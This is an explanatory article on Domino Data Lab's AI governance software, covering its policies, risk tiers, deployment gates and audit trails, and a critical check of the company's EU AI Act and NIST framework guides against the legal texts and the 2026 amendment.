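# Domino Data Lab's AI governance product and its EU AI Act guides

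## How Domino moved from machine learning operations into AI governance

Domino Data Lab is a San Francisco software company that sells large organisations a platform for building and running machine-learning models. Since late 2024 it has also sold Domino Governance, a product for deciding which of those models may go into use and for keeping proof of the decision. Products of this kind, known in the trade as AI governance software, record an organisation's AI systems, apply its rules to them and keep evidence that people followed the rules. Domino also publishes guides to the rules that create demand for this software, chiefly the European Union's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

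Domino Data Lab was founded in 2013. Most of its customers are subject to regulation or inspection. SiliconANGLE's *Domino Data Lab introduces new AI governance, data management features* (2025) names the ratings company Moody's and the drug and crop-science group Bayer, and the headlines on Domino Data Lab's *News & Press* page add the drug maker UCB and a US defense award. Its investors include Sequoia Capital, Coatue Management, NVIDIA, Snowflake, NetApp and the Swiss bank UBS. The company is not big, though. Patience (2026), in *Domino Data Lab*, an analyst's note from the Futurum Group, puts the staff at about 250 and the last primary funding round in October 2021. A buyer might consider this before relying on the company to keep records that an auditor may want in ten years.

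### Why a model-building platform led to governance

Machine learning operations, or MLOps, covers the tools and practices for building, deploying and monitoring models. On Domino, a data scientist opens a workspace, picks a software environment and a dataset, trains a model and registers it. The model then runs either as an endpoint (an address where other programs send data and get predictions back) or behind an app for business users. The deployed model is monitored for drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as real-world data diverges from the training data.

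According to Domino Data Lab (2024), its platform automatically logs models, data, code, software environments and their versions. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application in March and the applicant complains in September, after the model has been retrained twice. To explain the refusal, the bank has to find the March version of the model, the code and libraries that produced it, and the data it was trained on. Kjell Carlsson, then Domino's head of AI strategy, explained in SiliconANGLE's *Domino Data Lab seeks to embed governance in AI development* (2024) why many organisations can't do this: "those factors are often on entirely different systems that aren't linked."

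Banks needed such records long before anyone drafted an AI law. US banks have commonly based their policies on SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in April 2011. The supervisors defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. They expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models, document each one well enough for someone outside the project to understand how it works and where it fails, and have people independent of the developers validate it. Validation meant checking the reasoning and data behind the model, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The underlying principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the competence and standing to get a model changed. SR 11-7 was guidance, not a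 statute, and the supervisors' current text may differ from the 2011 version, so it is worth checking before drafting a policy.

Drug companies face a similar problem. They work under "good practice" (GxP) quality rules, and an inspector can ask them to trace a clinical statistic back to the data and code that produced it.

Domino was already selling to people who had to document and validate models, and it kept adding features they could use. Domino Data Lab's *Release Notes* for its older versions list better audit logs for models in October 2021, built-in monitoring in December 2021, revision histories for software environments in June 2022 and a model registry in 2023. None of these features determined who had to answer which questions, and who had to sign, before a model went live.

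Customers did that part by hand, mostly in spreadsheets, according to Carlsson. His colleague Ahmet Gyger described a customer that took three months to build a model and seven more to get it through review. This is only one unnamed customer, described by a company selling a remedy, so it is weak evidence of how long reviews usually take. But long delays are plausible, because a reviewer who cannot see the developer's systems has to ask for everything. Gyger spoke of weeks spent finding out whether a model had used personal data. A model that waits seven months may also have drifted before anyone uses it.

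### The releases, 2024 to 2026

Domino wrote about the EU AI Act before it had a governance product to sell. The order of events:

- 25 June 2024: a blog post, Domino Data Lab's *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), matches existing platform features to the Act's requirements and points readers to a "new" white paper, which the company offers as *The EU AI Act compliance simplified with Domino*.
- 8 October 2024: Domino announces Domino Governance, with an estimated 70% saving in time as the headline claim. General availability follows in November, and Domino Data Lab's *New Domino User Interface*, the notes for version 6.0, describes the product for customers who run their own installation.
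- 18 June 2025: the Spring 2025 release, which came out alongside version 6.1, adds a visual policy editor and a tool that blocks models from deployment when they miss a company's standards.
- December 2025 or January 2026: version 6.2 extends such blocks to apps and endpoints.
- 26 February 2026: the Winter Release, which Domino Data Lab's *Domino Introduces Fastest, Safest Path to Scale Enterprise Agentic AI Systems* (2026) announced, adds tracing and evaluation for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with a language model.
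- July 2026: Domino Cloud, the version that Domino hosts, gives apps their own review and approval page.
- August 2026: version 6.3 brings deployment gates for apps and agents, versioned policies and periodic re-approval to self-managed customers.
- 27 August 2026: Thomas Robinson, until then chief operating officer, replaces co-founder Nick Elprin as chief executive.

Two of these dates are uncertain. Domino Data Lab's *Domino 6.2.0 (January 2026)* (2026) dates that version to January, but the company's list of releases puts the matching features under December 2025, a minor discrepancy. The date of version 6.3 is less clear. Domino Data Lab's *Release Notes* on the newer documentation site put it in August 2026 but mark it "LA", with the highlights still "TBD", and the company last edited the detailed notes on 4 November. A customer with its own installation should check which version it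 has before relying on any 6.3 feature.

The June 2024 date matters more, because the blog post appeared about five weeks before the AI Act entered into force and more than three months before Domino Governance launched. Its claims are about the model registry, monitoring and review workflows of the time, so they aren't evidence about the policies and gates that came later.

Patience argues that the capabilities a company needs for the AI Act, including audit trails and control over what moves into production, were designed into the platform rather than retrofitted. The release history supports about half of this claim. Domino has long recorded code, data and versions, but it added deployment controls in stages. It presented its deployment block as new in June 2025. According to Domino Data Lab's *Domino Cloud release notes*, governance covered only projects and models until July 2026, and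 customers had to track app reviews outside Domino. On 23 November 2026, Domino fixed a fault that let people bypass a closed gate by creating a new app version without a governed bundle, the package of work to which a policy applies.

Domino also no longer leads its pitch with governance. Domino Data Lab's *Domino Appoints Thomas Robinson CEO to Lead Company into AI Solutions Era* (2026) describes a move towards being an "enterprise AI solutions platform provider". Domino's engineers work inside a customer's environment and build applications with the customer, such as a research agent for an investment firm. Elprin stays on as chief product officer, president and chairman. In an interview at an event about Domino, reported by Wilson (2026) in *Enterprise AI moves closer to business value*, Robinson described governance as three layers beneath the applications: a policy engine that gates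 projects from start to delivery, monitoring in production, and a human who answers for the outcome. Government has also become a bigger part of the business. While Robinson was still chief operating officer, Domino Data Lab reported that its public-sector revenue had doubled in a year, without giving the starting figure.

### The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk.

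At the top are nine banned practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial-recognition databases. Below them come high-risk systems, which reach that class by one of two routes. Some serve a sensitive purpose on a list in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring applicants for credit, sorting CVs or marking exams. Others are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates under Annex I, such as a lift or a toy. (Article 6 holds the actual test, with exceptions.) High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban:

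- risk assessment and mitigation
- good-quality datasets
- logging
- detailed technical documentation
- clear information for the organisation using the system
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Logging and documentation are things an MLOps platform does anyway, and this overlap is the factual core of Domino's sales argument.

The third level covers disclosure. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as AI-generated. The Act adds no rules for the fourth level, minimal risk. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU at this level, including spam filters.

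The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Matheson's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a law firm's guide, quotes the definition of such a model as one that is trained on a large amount of data, "displays significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Large generative models are the clearest example. Makers of general-purpose models must meet transparency and copyright requirements. If a model is capable or widespread enough to pose "systemic risk", they must also assess and mitigate its risks. A company that only builds an application on someone else's model does not ordinarily take on these duties, though it may have others for the application.

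A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. Domino's customers will often be both, because "putting into service" includes first use by the developer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model and runs it on European applicants, for example, is both provider and deployer, and Matheson notes that such a company must meet both sets of duties.

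The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Parliament and Council therefore changed the timetable through an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The main dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

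| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
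| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

Everything down to the row for 2 December 2026 now applies. Any guide that still gives August 2026 for the high-risk duties is out of date.

Even with the sixteen-month delay, companies may have little time to prepare using the official guidelines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish guidelines under the amended Act. If the Commission takes until that deadline, companies would get its official interpretation about four months before the duties begin.

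Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone high-risk system on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company using this exemption will need to show what changed and when, and a version history helps with that.

Cooley lists 2 August 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. But Article 111(2) of the 2024 text already set that date as the end of the exemption for older public-sector systems. It is therefore safer for Domino's government customers to assume that a system new to the market in 2028 gets no extra time from it.

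### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, with no fine for ignoring it and no official certification. It organises the work into four functions.

Govern covers the organisation's standing policies, roles, training and accountability, and applies throughout the other three. Under Map, the organisation sets out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, using numbers where it can and judgement elsewhere. Manage covers how it responds to them, including whether to go ahead at all, how to handle incidents and when to retire the system. For its credit model, the bank would identify unfair refusals as a risk under Map and compare refusal rates between groups of applicants under Measure. Under Manage, whoever had already been given the authority under Govern would decide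 whether the gap is tolerable.

NIST breaks the functions down into 72 more specific outcomes, but it does not set a maximum acceptable gap in refusal rates. It leaves risk tolerance to the organisation and the laws that apply to it. Domino launched its governance product with templates based on the NIST framework and the AI Act. A customer that starts from the NIST template still has to set its own pass marks.

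## Setting up a policy, a risk tier and a deployment gate in Domino

Suppose an employer builds a model on Domino that ranks job applicants based on their applications, and recruiters interview from the top of the list. Before anyone uses the model, the employer wants a written account of what it does, a fairness test, a signature from someone outside the team, and a block on deployment until that person signs. Domino Governance has a mechanism for each, but the employer has to supply most of the content. Domino Data Lab says compliance is "defined entirely by your policies".

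### Writing the policy

Only someone with the GovernanceAdmin role can create, edit or publish a policy. This administrator starts from a blank policy or a template and works in one of two editors. The Policy Builder is a set of forms that generates YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The code editor shows the YAML itself. When the builder came out, Domino Data Lab's *What's new in Domino Spring 25* promised "No scripting required", which is true of stages, questions and approvers. Administrators still have to write gates in YAML, according to Domino Data Lab. More complicated rules need expressions in the programming language Go.

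A policy divides the work into stages. Each stage can hold evidence (such as questions, file uploads and automated checks) and approvals by named users or organisations. For the ranking model, the employer might use four stages: use case, development, validation and deployment. A YAML setting makes the stages unlock strictly in order, so a bundle can't move on while a required question is unanswered. Until 4 November 2026, Domino Cloud skipped this check when someone moved several bundles at once, as Domino Data Lab (2026) disclosed in its notes on the fix.

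Visibility rules show a question or a whole section of a policy only when an earlier answer, or the bundle's risk tier, meets a condition, so not everyone has to answer every question. If the risk tiers are set correctly, a sales forecast can get a shorter form than a hiring model.

### What the sample risk tier measures

The tier comes from a classification rule, a short piece of code that turns answers into a label. Domino Data Lab's *Define Domino Governance policies* contains a complete sample. The user rates the model risk as High or Low, then says whether they expect a Major, Moderate or Minor change in the model's output. The rule sets the tier to High if the first answer is High or the second is Major, and to Low otherwise.

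| Model risk, as the user rates it | Major change | Moderate change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Low | High | Low | Low |

Four of the six combinations give High. But a data scientist who sees the ranking model as a small update to an older one could sincerely answer Low and Minor, and the tier would be Low. Neither question is about what the model is for or whom it affects, so the rule doesn't distinguish a hiring model from a forecast of canteen demand, and the tier mostly reflects the user's own opinion. The tier also has very little effect in this sample. High reveals one extra text box, with a label explaining that the box appears only when the classification is High.

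Domino offers the sample as code to copy and paste into a first policy, and it contains a dummy link and a question called "Test visibility rule". It isn't an EU AI Act template, for which this would be a bad result. The AI Act template that came with the launch is separate. Enterprise AI World's *Domino Debuts Fully Configurable Centralized End to End AI Governance* describes that template as customisable, and Domino's documentation explains how to pick a template from a menu, but neither shows its questions or its classification rule. A buyer should ask to see both, then test them on a hiring model, giving the least alarming honest answers.

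### The Article 6 test

Article 6 of the EU AI Act gives the exact conditions for both routes to high-risk status, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI (July 30 2026)* (2026) contains the full text of the amended article.

Under the product route, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The amendment narrowed this route. Software that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A third-party assessment required only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, doesn't count either. The route doesn't apply to the ranking model, which isn't part of a covered product such as a lift or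 a toy.

The Annex III route does, because recruitment is on the list. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the scope as including targeted job ads, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption is open to a system whose purpose is one of these:

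- to perform a narrow procedural task
- to improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- to prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III

A system that profiles people can't use any of these exemptions. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. A model that ranks applicants by suitability does this, so it is high-risk regardless of how small the update is or how accurate the model is.

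The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also support this. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, their high-risk examples include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates where the scores are the primary input to the decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, call the guidelines "not strictly binding", but the profiling rule is in the Act itself.

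A tool that only converts CVs into a common layout has a better claim to the exemption, because the Commission gives reorganising information as an example of a support task, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The employer, as provider, would still have to write down its assessment before putting the tool into service, including why the tool does not profile anyone, and register the tool in the EU database. The 2026 amendment kept both duties and only simplified registration, according to recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It also left the Annex III test and its exceptions unchanged, apart from the later start date.

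### Encoding the test as a rule

A company can put this logic into a Domino classification rule. A system is high-risk if it meets the product test, or if it has an Annex III use and either profiles people or fits no exception. The table illustrates such a rule, but it is not Domino's template or official guidance.

| Meets both product conditions | Annex III use | Profiles people | Article 6(3) exception applies | Tier |
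|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any answer | Any answer | Any answer | High |
| No | Yes | Yes | Any answer | High |
| No | Yes | No | No | High |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Exempt: document and register |
| No | No | Any answer | Any answer | Not high-risk |

The ranking model falls in the second row. Exempt systems have their own tier because labeling them "Low" would hide the paperwork they still need. The table leaves out the banned practices and the disclosure duties, so a real policy would need separate questions for those. It would also need a note on machinery, which the amendment moved to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's articles apply directly, even to a high-risk system.

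A better rule still doesn't check its inputs, though. Domino Data Lab's *Glossary of governance terms* defines classification rules as rules that work on the answers to evidence questions, and somebody who answers No to the Annex III question gets the lowest tier. A concrete question such as "Does the system score, rank or filter job applicants?" is harder to get wrong than "How would you rate the model risk?" The employer could also put these questions in a first stage that the legal department has to approve, so that a second person can catch a wrong answer before the tier shapes the rest of the review.

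### The bundle and its evidence

Once the administrator has published the policy, a data scientist or other project member, whom Domino calls the practitioner, prepares the model for review. The practitioner creates a governed bundle in the project, gives it a name and summary, and selects one or more policies. Domino then sets up an Evidence notebook with the stages and questions from each policy. The practitioner answers the questions and attaches the ranking model, the validation report and a snapshot of the training data. Domino saves the answers automatically, and each one can reveal further questions.

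Domino also shows whether the bundle is compliant, but this label reflects progress through the company's own policy, not compliance with the law. Domino Data Lab's *Work with bundles* defines a policy as compliant when the team has every stage approval up to the current stage. The sample policy has its first stage approval in the third stage, so a bundle could count as compliant before anyone had reviewed it.

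Some of the evidence comes from automated metrics checks, which compare a number the team recorded with the model against a threshold. Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply, and the model shortlists 20 of the women and 45 of the men. The selection rates are 10% and 15%, a ratio of 0.67. If the policy requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the check fails when the bundle enters the stage, and Domino creates a finding, which is a recorded issue for someone to resolve. The check also fails if the number is missing. A failed check doesn't stop the process, and Domino Data Lab's *Automated checks* says the approver decides whether to proceed. Metrics checks accept only numeric thresholds and don't recompute the recorded number.

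For that, the employer needs a scripted check. Domino runs the employer's own test code as a job, puts the resulting text, table or chart in the notebook, and links to the run so that a reviewer can reproduce it. This is stronger evidence than a number someone logged earlier. Domino's marketing describes shared scripts that governance teams apply consistently across models, but Domino requires the script to be among the project's own files before the check can run, so the people whose model is under review may be able to edit the test, depending on their permissions. A reviewer should open the link and confirm which version ran.

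After deployment, a monitoring check relies on the separate Domino Model Monitoring component to detect drift and data-quality problems. When the component detects one, Domino adds a high-severity finding to the bundle and assigns an owner. Domino Data Lab's *Monitoring checks* says the component must be running and someone must attach the endpoint to the bundle before setting up the check. Since November 2026, Domino Cloud skips monitoring checks wherever the component is missing or off, and no longer requires them for approval, so a policy may include a drift check that isn't running.

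### Sign-off and the deployment gate

When a practitioner requests a review, the approver gets a task. Practitioners can't approve stages, according to Domino Data Lab's *Roles and security*. But a policy can name a whole organisation as approver, so the employer has to make sure the model's own developers aren't members of that organisation.

If the evidence is good enough, the approver signs. If it is nearly good enough, the approver can approve with findings attached, such as a requirement that the team explain the gap in selection rates by 31 January. The team can then move to the next stage, but Domino automatically revokes the approval if any finding is unresolved by its due date. This is sensible, because people tend to forget the conditions on a paper approval once the model is live.

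A gate blocks deployment until the required approvals are given. In the YAML, the administrator names the action to block, the settings that trigger the block and the approvals that lift it. The triggers in Domino Data Lab's documentation are the hardware tier (the class of machine) and the data plane (where the work runs). The risk tier is not a trigger, so a High classification does not block deployment by itself. The documentation's example blocks deployment on two named hardware tiers, so an employer that copied it would leave deployment on every other tier unblocked. The keyword "any" extends the block to all hardware tiers.

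The gate blocks deployment of the ranking model until the validation approval exists, and Domino logs each decision. Domino checks again on restart, and the restart fails with an error if the approver has withdrawn the approval. The documentation doesn't describe Domino shutting down a model that is already running, so an employer that loses confidence in its ranking model should plan to stop it by hand. The employer should also test how a conditional approval affects its gates, because Domino Data Lab's *Create revalidation config for an approval* lists "ConditionallyApproved" and "Approved" as separate statuses.

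Domino's gates apply only to deploying a published app, an agent or a model endpoint, and previews of draft apps are exempt. The claim in Domino's 2025 announcement of gates, "If it's not approved, it doesn't ship", is therefore too broad. A data scientist could run the ranking model as a scheduled job, write the results to a spreadsheet and email it to the recruiters without triggering a gate. Gates also work only in projects where someone has attached a bundle with a gating policy.

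Mandatory policies, which reached Domino Cloud on 28 July 2026, partly close this last gap. An administrator selects the policies that every app must have, and Domino attaches their latest versions whenever someone creates a new app version. If the app has no bundle, Domino creates one. Administrators can remove these policies but practitioners can't, and Domino reattaches a removed policy to the next app version if it is still on the mandatory list. If recruiters see the ranking through a Domino app, and the mandatory policy contains a gate, the team can no longer avoid the gate by leaving the policy off.

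The feature covers only apps. If the employer's recruitment software calls the same model through an endpoint, the team still decides whether to attach the policy. Agents have the same weakness. Version 6.3 can gate them, but Domino Data Lab describes this as working through a bundle that someone links. An app that was already running when the administrator turned on the feature is unaffected until it gets a new version.

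### Renewal, policy changes and records

Approvals can expire, and in version 6.3 the schedule follows fixed calendar dates, regardless of when the approval was first signed. Domino's example is a 30-day renewal window that recurs every year from 1 January 2026. During the window, the approval is "Pending Expiration" and the bundle remains compliant. If nobody renews in time, the approval becomes "Expired" and the bundle becomes non-compliant. A fixed calendar suits a company that revalidates everything at once, but a ranking model approved in late November could be due for renewal within weeks. Since June 2026, Domino Cloud has also offered a schedule that counts from the first approval.

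Domino Data Lab lets a bundle's contributors and approvers override the review schedule for their own bundle without changing the policy, so an employer that promises its auditors a yearly review should check for overrides.

The employer will probably want to revise its policy questions when the Commission finishes its high-risk guidelines. Domino doesn't allow edits to a published policy, so that each approval stays tied to the text in force when the approver signed. Instead, the administrator drafts a new version, records the reason for the change, and can compare it with the old one side by side. When publishing it, they decide whether the update is mandatory, which bundles it affects and whether those bundles' existing approvals stand. A mandatory update puts the bundles out of compliance and freezes them until someone upgrades them, while an optional one only produces a warning. If the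 employer added a question about profiling, it would want to make the update mandatory for its hiring models and revoke their approvals, because those approvals didn't cover the new question.

Domino keeps a history tab for each bundle and an audit trail for the whole installation. The history tab shows what changed, when and by whom. A reviewer can send a bundle back to the first stage, which clears its answers and approvals, and the history records the reset. The audit trail covers user activity and can be exported to a spreadsheet file. Domino advertises retention of up to 30 years, depending on the customer's settings, but the default is five years, according to a July 2026 release note. An employer that may have to explain a 2028 rejection in 2035 would need to change that setting before the entries disappear.

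## Checking Domino's EU AI Act and NIST guides against the source texts

In its product documentation, Domino leaves the content of a policy to the customer. It promises more in its guides, and a company that relies on them when writing its policy could misjudge what the law requires and how much of it the software covers.

### What Domino has published

The main guides, in order of date:

- 13 June 2024, conference talk: Gale (2024), in *Navigating EU AI Act compliance*, advised chief data, information and risk officers at a Domino event in London. Adam Gale works for NetApp, one of Domino's investors.
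- 25 June 2024, blog post: a director of product marketing at Domino Data Lab matches the platform to seven requirements of the AI Act.
- June 2024 or earlier, white paper: *The EU AI Act compliance simplified with Domino* is for IT, risk and business executives. Domino Data Lab gives the text only to people who fill in a form.
- October 2024, impact brief: Domino Data Lab's *Adopting the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to ensure safety and compliance* (2024) is for government agencies.
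- 14 November 2024, podcast: Domino Data Lab's *The EU AI Act* (2024) is a 46-minute conversation with Gale about the Act's requirements, its grey areas and its overlap with data protection law and the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance.
- Undated, webinars: Domino Data Lab's *Tackling the EU AI Act* features Gale and Kjell Carlsson, and is for regulated companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In Domino Data Lab's *AI governance in uncertain times*, Ahmet Gyger and the Forrester analyst Brandon Purcell address IT and data science leaders.

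Domino also released surveys in 2024 and 2025, and it reuses their figures in its sales material.

Domino doesn't appear to have revised any of the guides after the July 2026 amendment. In October 2026, it was still advertising the Gale webinar as about the "new EU AI Act", with no mention of the amendment. Anyone who obtains the white paper should check whether it still gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. The blog post's problems were already there in 2024, and the new timetable doesn't contradict it because it gives no start dates.

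### Risk categories and fines

According to the post, the AI Act has three risk categories: high, limited and minimal. Domino Data Lab mentions bans only as something high-risk systems may face. Gale had correctly listed four levels at a Domino event twelve days earlier, with unacceptable risk at the top. A reader of the post could think a ban is the penalty for managing a high-risk system badly. But using emotion recognition on employees is illegal however well a company documents it, apart from narrow medical and safety exceptions.

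The post's description of high-risk systems is also too vague to use for classifying systems. It mentions critical infrastructure and applications that could significantly harm people or the environment. An employer might not recognise its applicant-ranking model in that description, although the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment.

Domino then wrongly warns that failure to meet the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to 7% of global revenue. The penalty rules reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* set the top tier, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, for banned practices. For breaches of the provider and deployer duties, *Article 99* sets a maximum of €15 million or 3%. The higher amount applies, except for smaller companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would therefore risk up to €60 million over its ranking model, not €140 million.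 The amendment has since added daily penalties for some continuing breaches, in Article 75c, so the total may exceed the one-off fine.

### The seven claims

The post doesn't cite articles, so the table matches each claim to the Act by subject.

| Domino's claim | Article | What Domino can supply | What remains for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model registry, reproducibility and monitoring help teams assess and reduce risk | 9 | Test records and drift alerts | Identify foreseeable harms and misuse; decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
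| Central access control and lineage cover data governance | 10 | The origin and versions of the data; access controls | Judge whether the data represent the people affected; look for bias and gaps |
| Review workflows and model cards cover quality management | 17 | Review steps and test records | Build the rest of an organisation-wide system |
| Human reviewers approve models before deployment | 14 | Proof that somebody reviewed the model | Enable people to monitor, override and stop the system in use |
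| Automatic model cards give complete documentation | 11 | Much of the technical detail | Describe purpose, limits and oversight; keep the file current |
| Integrated monitoring and registration track compliance | 72 and 49 | Performance monitoring and an internal inventory | Write a monitoring plan; register in the EU database |
| Reproducible results and platform security provide transparency and robustness | 13 and 15 | Repeatable runs and a secure workspace | Write instructions for deployers; test the model against attack |

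Technical documentation is the requirement that Domino's platform fits best. Article 11, one of the amended provisions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a provider to draw up the documentation before the system goes into service and keep it up to date. Domino's automatic records supply much of the content. On Domino Data Lab's *Responsible AI* page, the chief data scientist of the insurer Allstate describes being able to return to any past project and recreate the model for a regulator. Domino chose the testimonial, but the benefit is consistent with how the platform works.

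The post overstates when it calls the documentation "complete, audit-ready". A model card can include the system's intended purpose only if somebody has decided on it and written it down. The provider must also keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If the documentation refers to entries in Domino's audit trail, the trail's default five-year retention period is too short.

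Lineage matches Article 10 nearly as well. It can show where the training data came from and how the team cleaned them, which the article covers, but not whether the data suit the purpose. If the employer trained its ranking model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, Domino could trace every row correctly while the model learned any prejudice in those decisions.

Testing for that prejudice may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. Among other things, they had to delete the data once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first. The amendment moved the rules to a new Article 4a and, Orrick notes, extended the legal basis for some of this processing. A company that keeps dataset snapshots in Domino as evidence should check that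 it isn't keeping data it has to delete.

Monitoring and automated tests support part of Article 9, which requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set beforehand. Domino's metrics checks can apply them. But Article 9 starts with identifying possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including harm from foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer should consider before launch that recruiters might use the hiring score to choose whom to make redundant. Drift monitoring won't detect that use, though it may show that this year's applicants differ from last year's.

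#### Oversight happens while the system is in use

Domino's fourth claim confuses two kinds of human involvement. Domino means that reviewers examine a model before deployment, but *Article 14* of the EU AI Act concerns oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

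The recruiters and their managers oversee the ranking model. They need to see why an applicant ranked 80th and be able to interview that applicant anyway. A reviewer can check before deployment that the app lets them do both, and a Domino policy could require a demonstration, but the reviewer's approval isn't itself the oversight.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's Futurium platform rather than an official interpretation, describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. The question is whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system displayed and which model version produced it. Domino's records could help with the model version, but the hospital would need its own application to record the rest.

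#### Quality management covers the organisation

The third claim treats quality management as a way of producing good models. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen parts of a quality management system that the provider must document in written policies, procedures and instructions. Domino can contribute to perhaps five of them: quality control during development, testing, data management, monitoring and record-keeping. The list also includes a strategy for regulatory compliance, serious-incident reporting, communication with authorities, resources, and the responsibilities of management and staff. A company could describe all of these in Domino, but people would still have to do the work described.

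A provider starting from nothing might do better to begin with EN 18286, the European standard for this purpose. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes the standard. Following it creates a legal presumption of conformity only after the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, so the provider should check whether that has happened.

Many of Domino's customers are banks and insurers. Article 17 treats financial institutions that comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law as having met most of the quality-system duty. They must still meet the requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. A US bank can't rely on its SR 11-7 programme alone to qualify, because SR 11-7 isn't EU law.

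#### Registration, instructions and attacks

The sixth claim uses "registration" differently from the Act. Adding a model to Domino's registry puts it in the company's own catalogue. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires the provider to register itself and its Annex III system in an EU database before the system goes on the market or into service. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, which affects Domino's growing government business. Critical infrastructure systems are instead registered at national level, and law enforcement and migration systems go into a non-public section of the database. The database already has a website, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, though its pages are labelled "POC", presumably for proof of concept.

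In the seventh claim, Domino equates transparency with being able to reproduce a result. That helps an investigator, but Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. On security, Domino can keep intruders out of the workspace, but Article 15 also covers inputs that trick the model. An applicant can do this without access to Domino by hiding keywords in white text on a CV.

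### Duties missing from the post

Article 12 of the Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it operated. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Domino's audit trail records what users did on the platform, such as approving a bundle. For the ranking model, the employer would also want its app to record each time the model scored an application, with the model version and the result, because a history of approvals doesn't include that information.

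The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment under Article 43. For a recruitment system, this is an internal procedure that the employer carries out itself. Some biometric systems need an outside body to examine the quality system and the technical documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Applying Domino's "compliant" label completes none of these steps. The blog post refers readers to the white paper for "assessment requirements", so the white paper may cover the conformity assessment.

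Deployers have separate duties from providers, and Domino barely distinguishes the two roles in the post. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a deployer must take measures to use the system as its instructions specify. The European Commission's *Article 26* says that an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 27 also requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank with the credit model would have to do one, but a private employer with a ranking model generally wouldn't.

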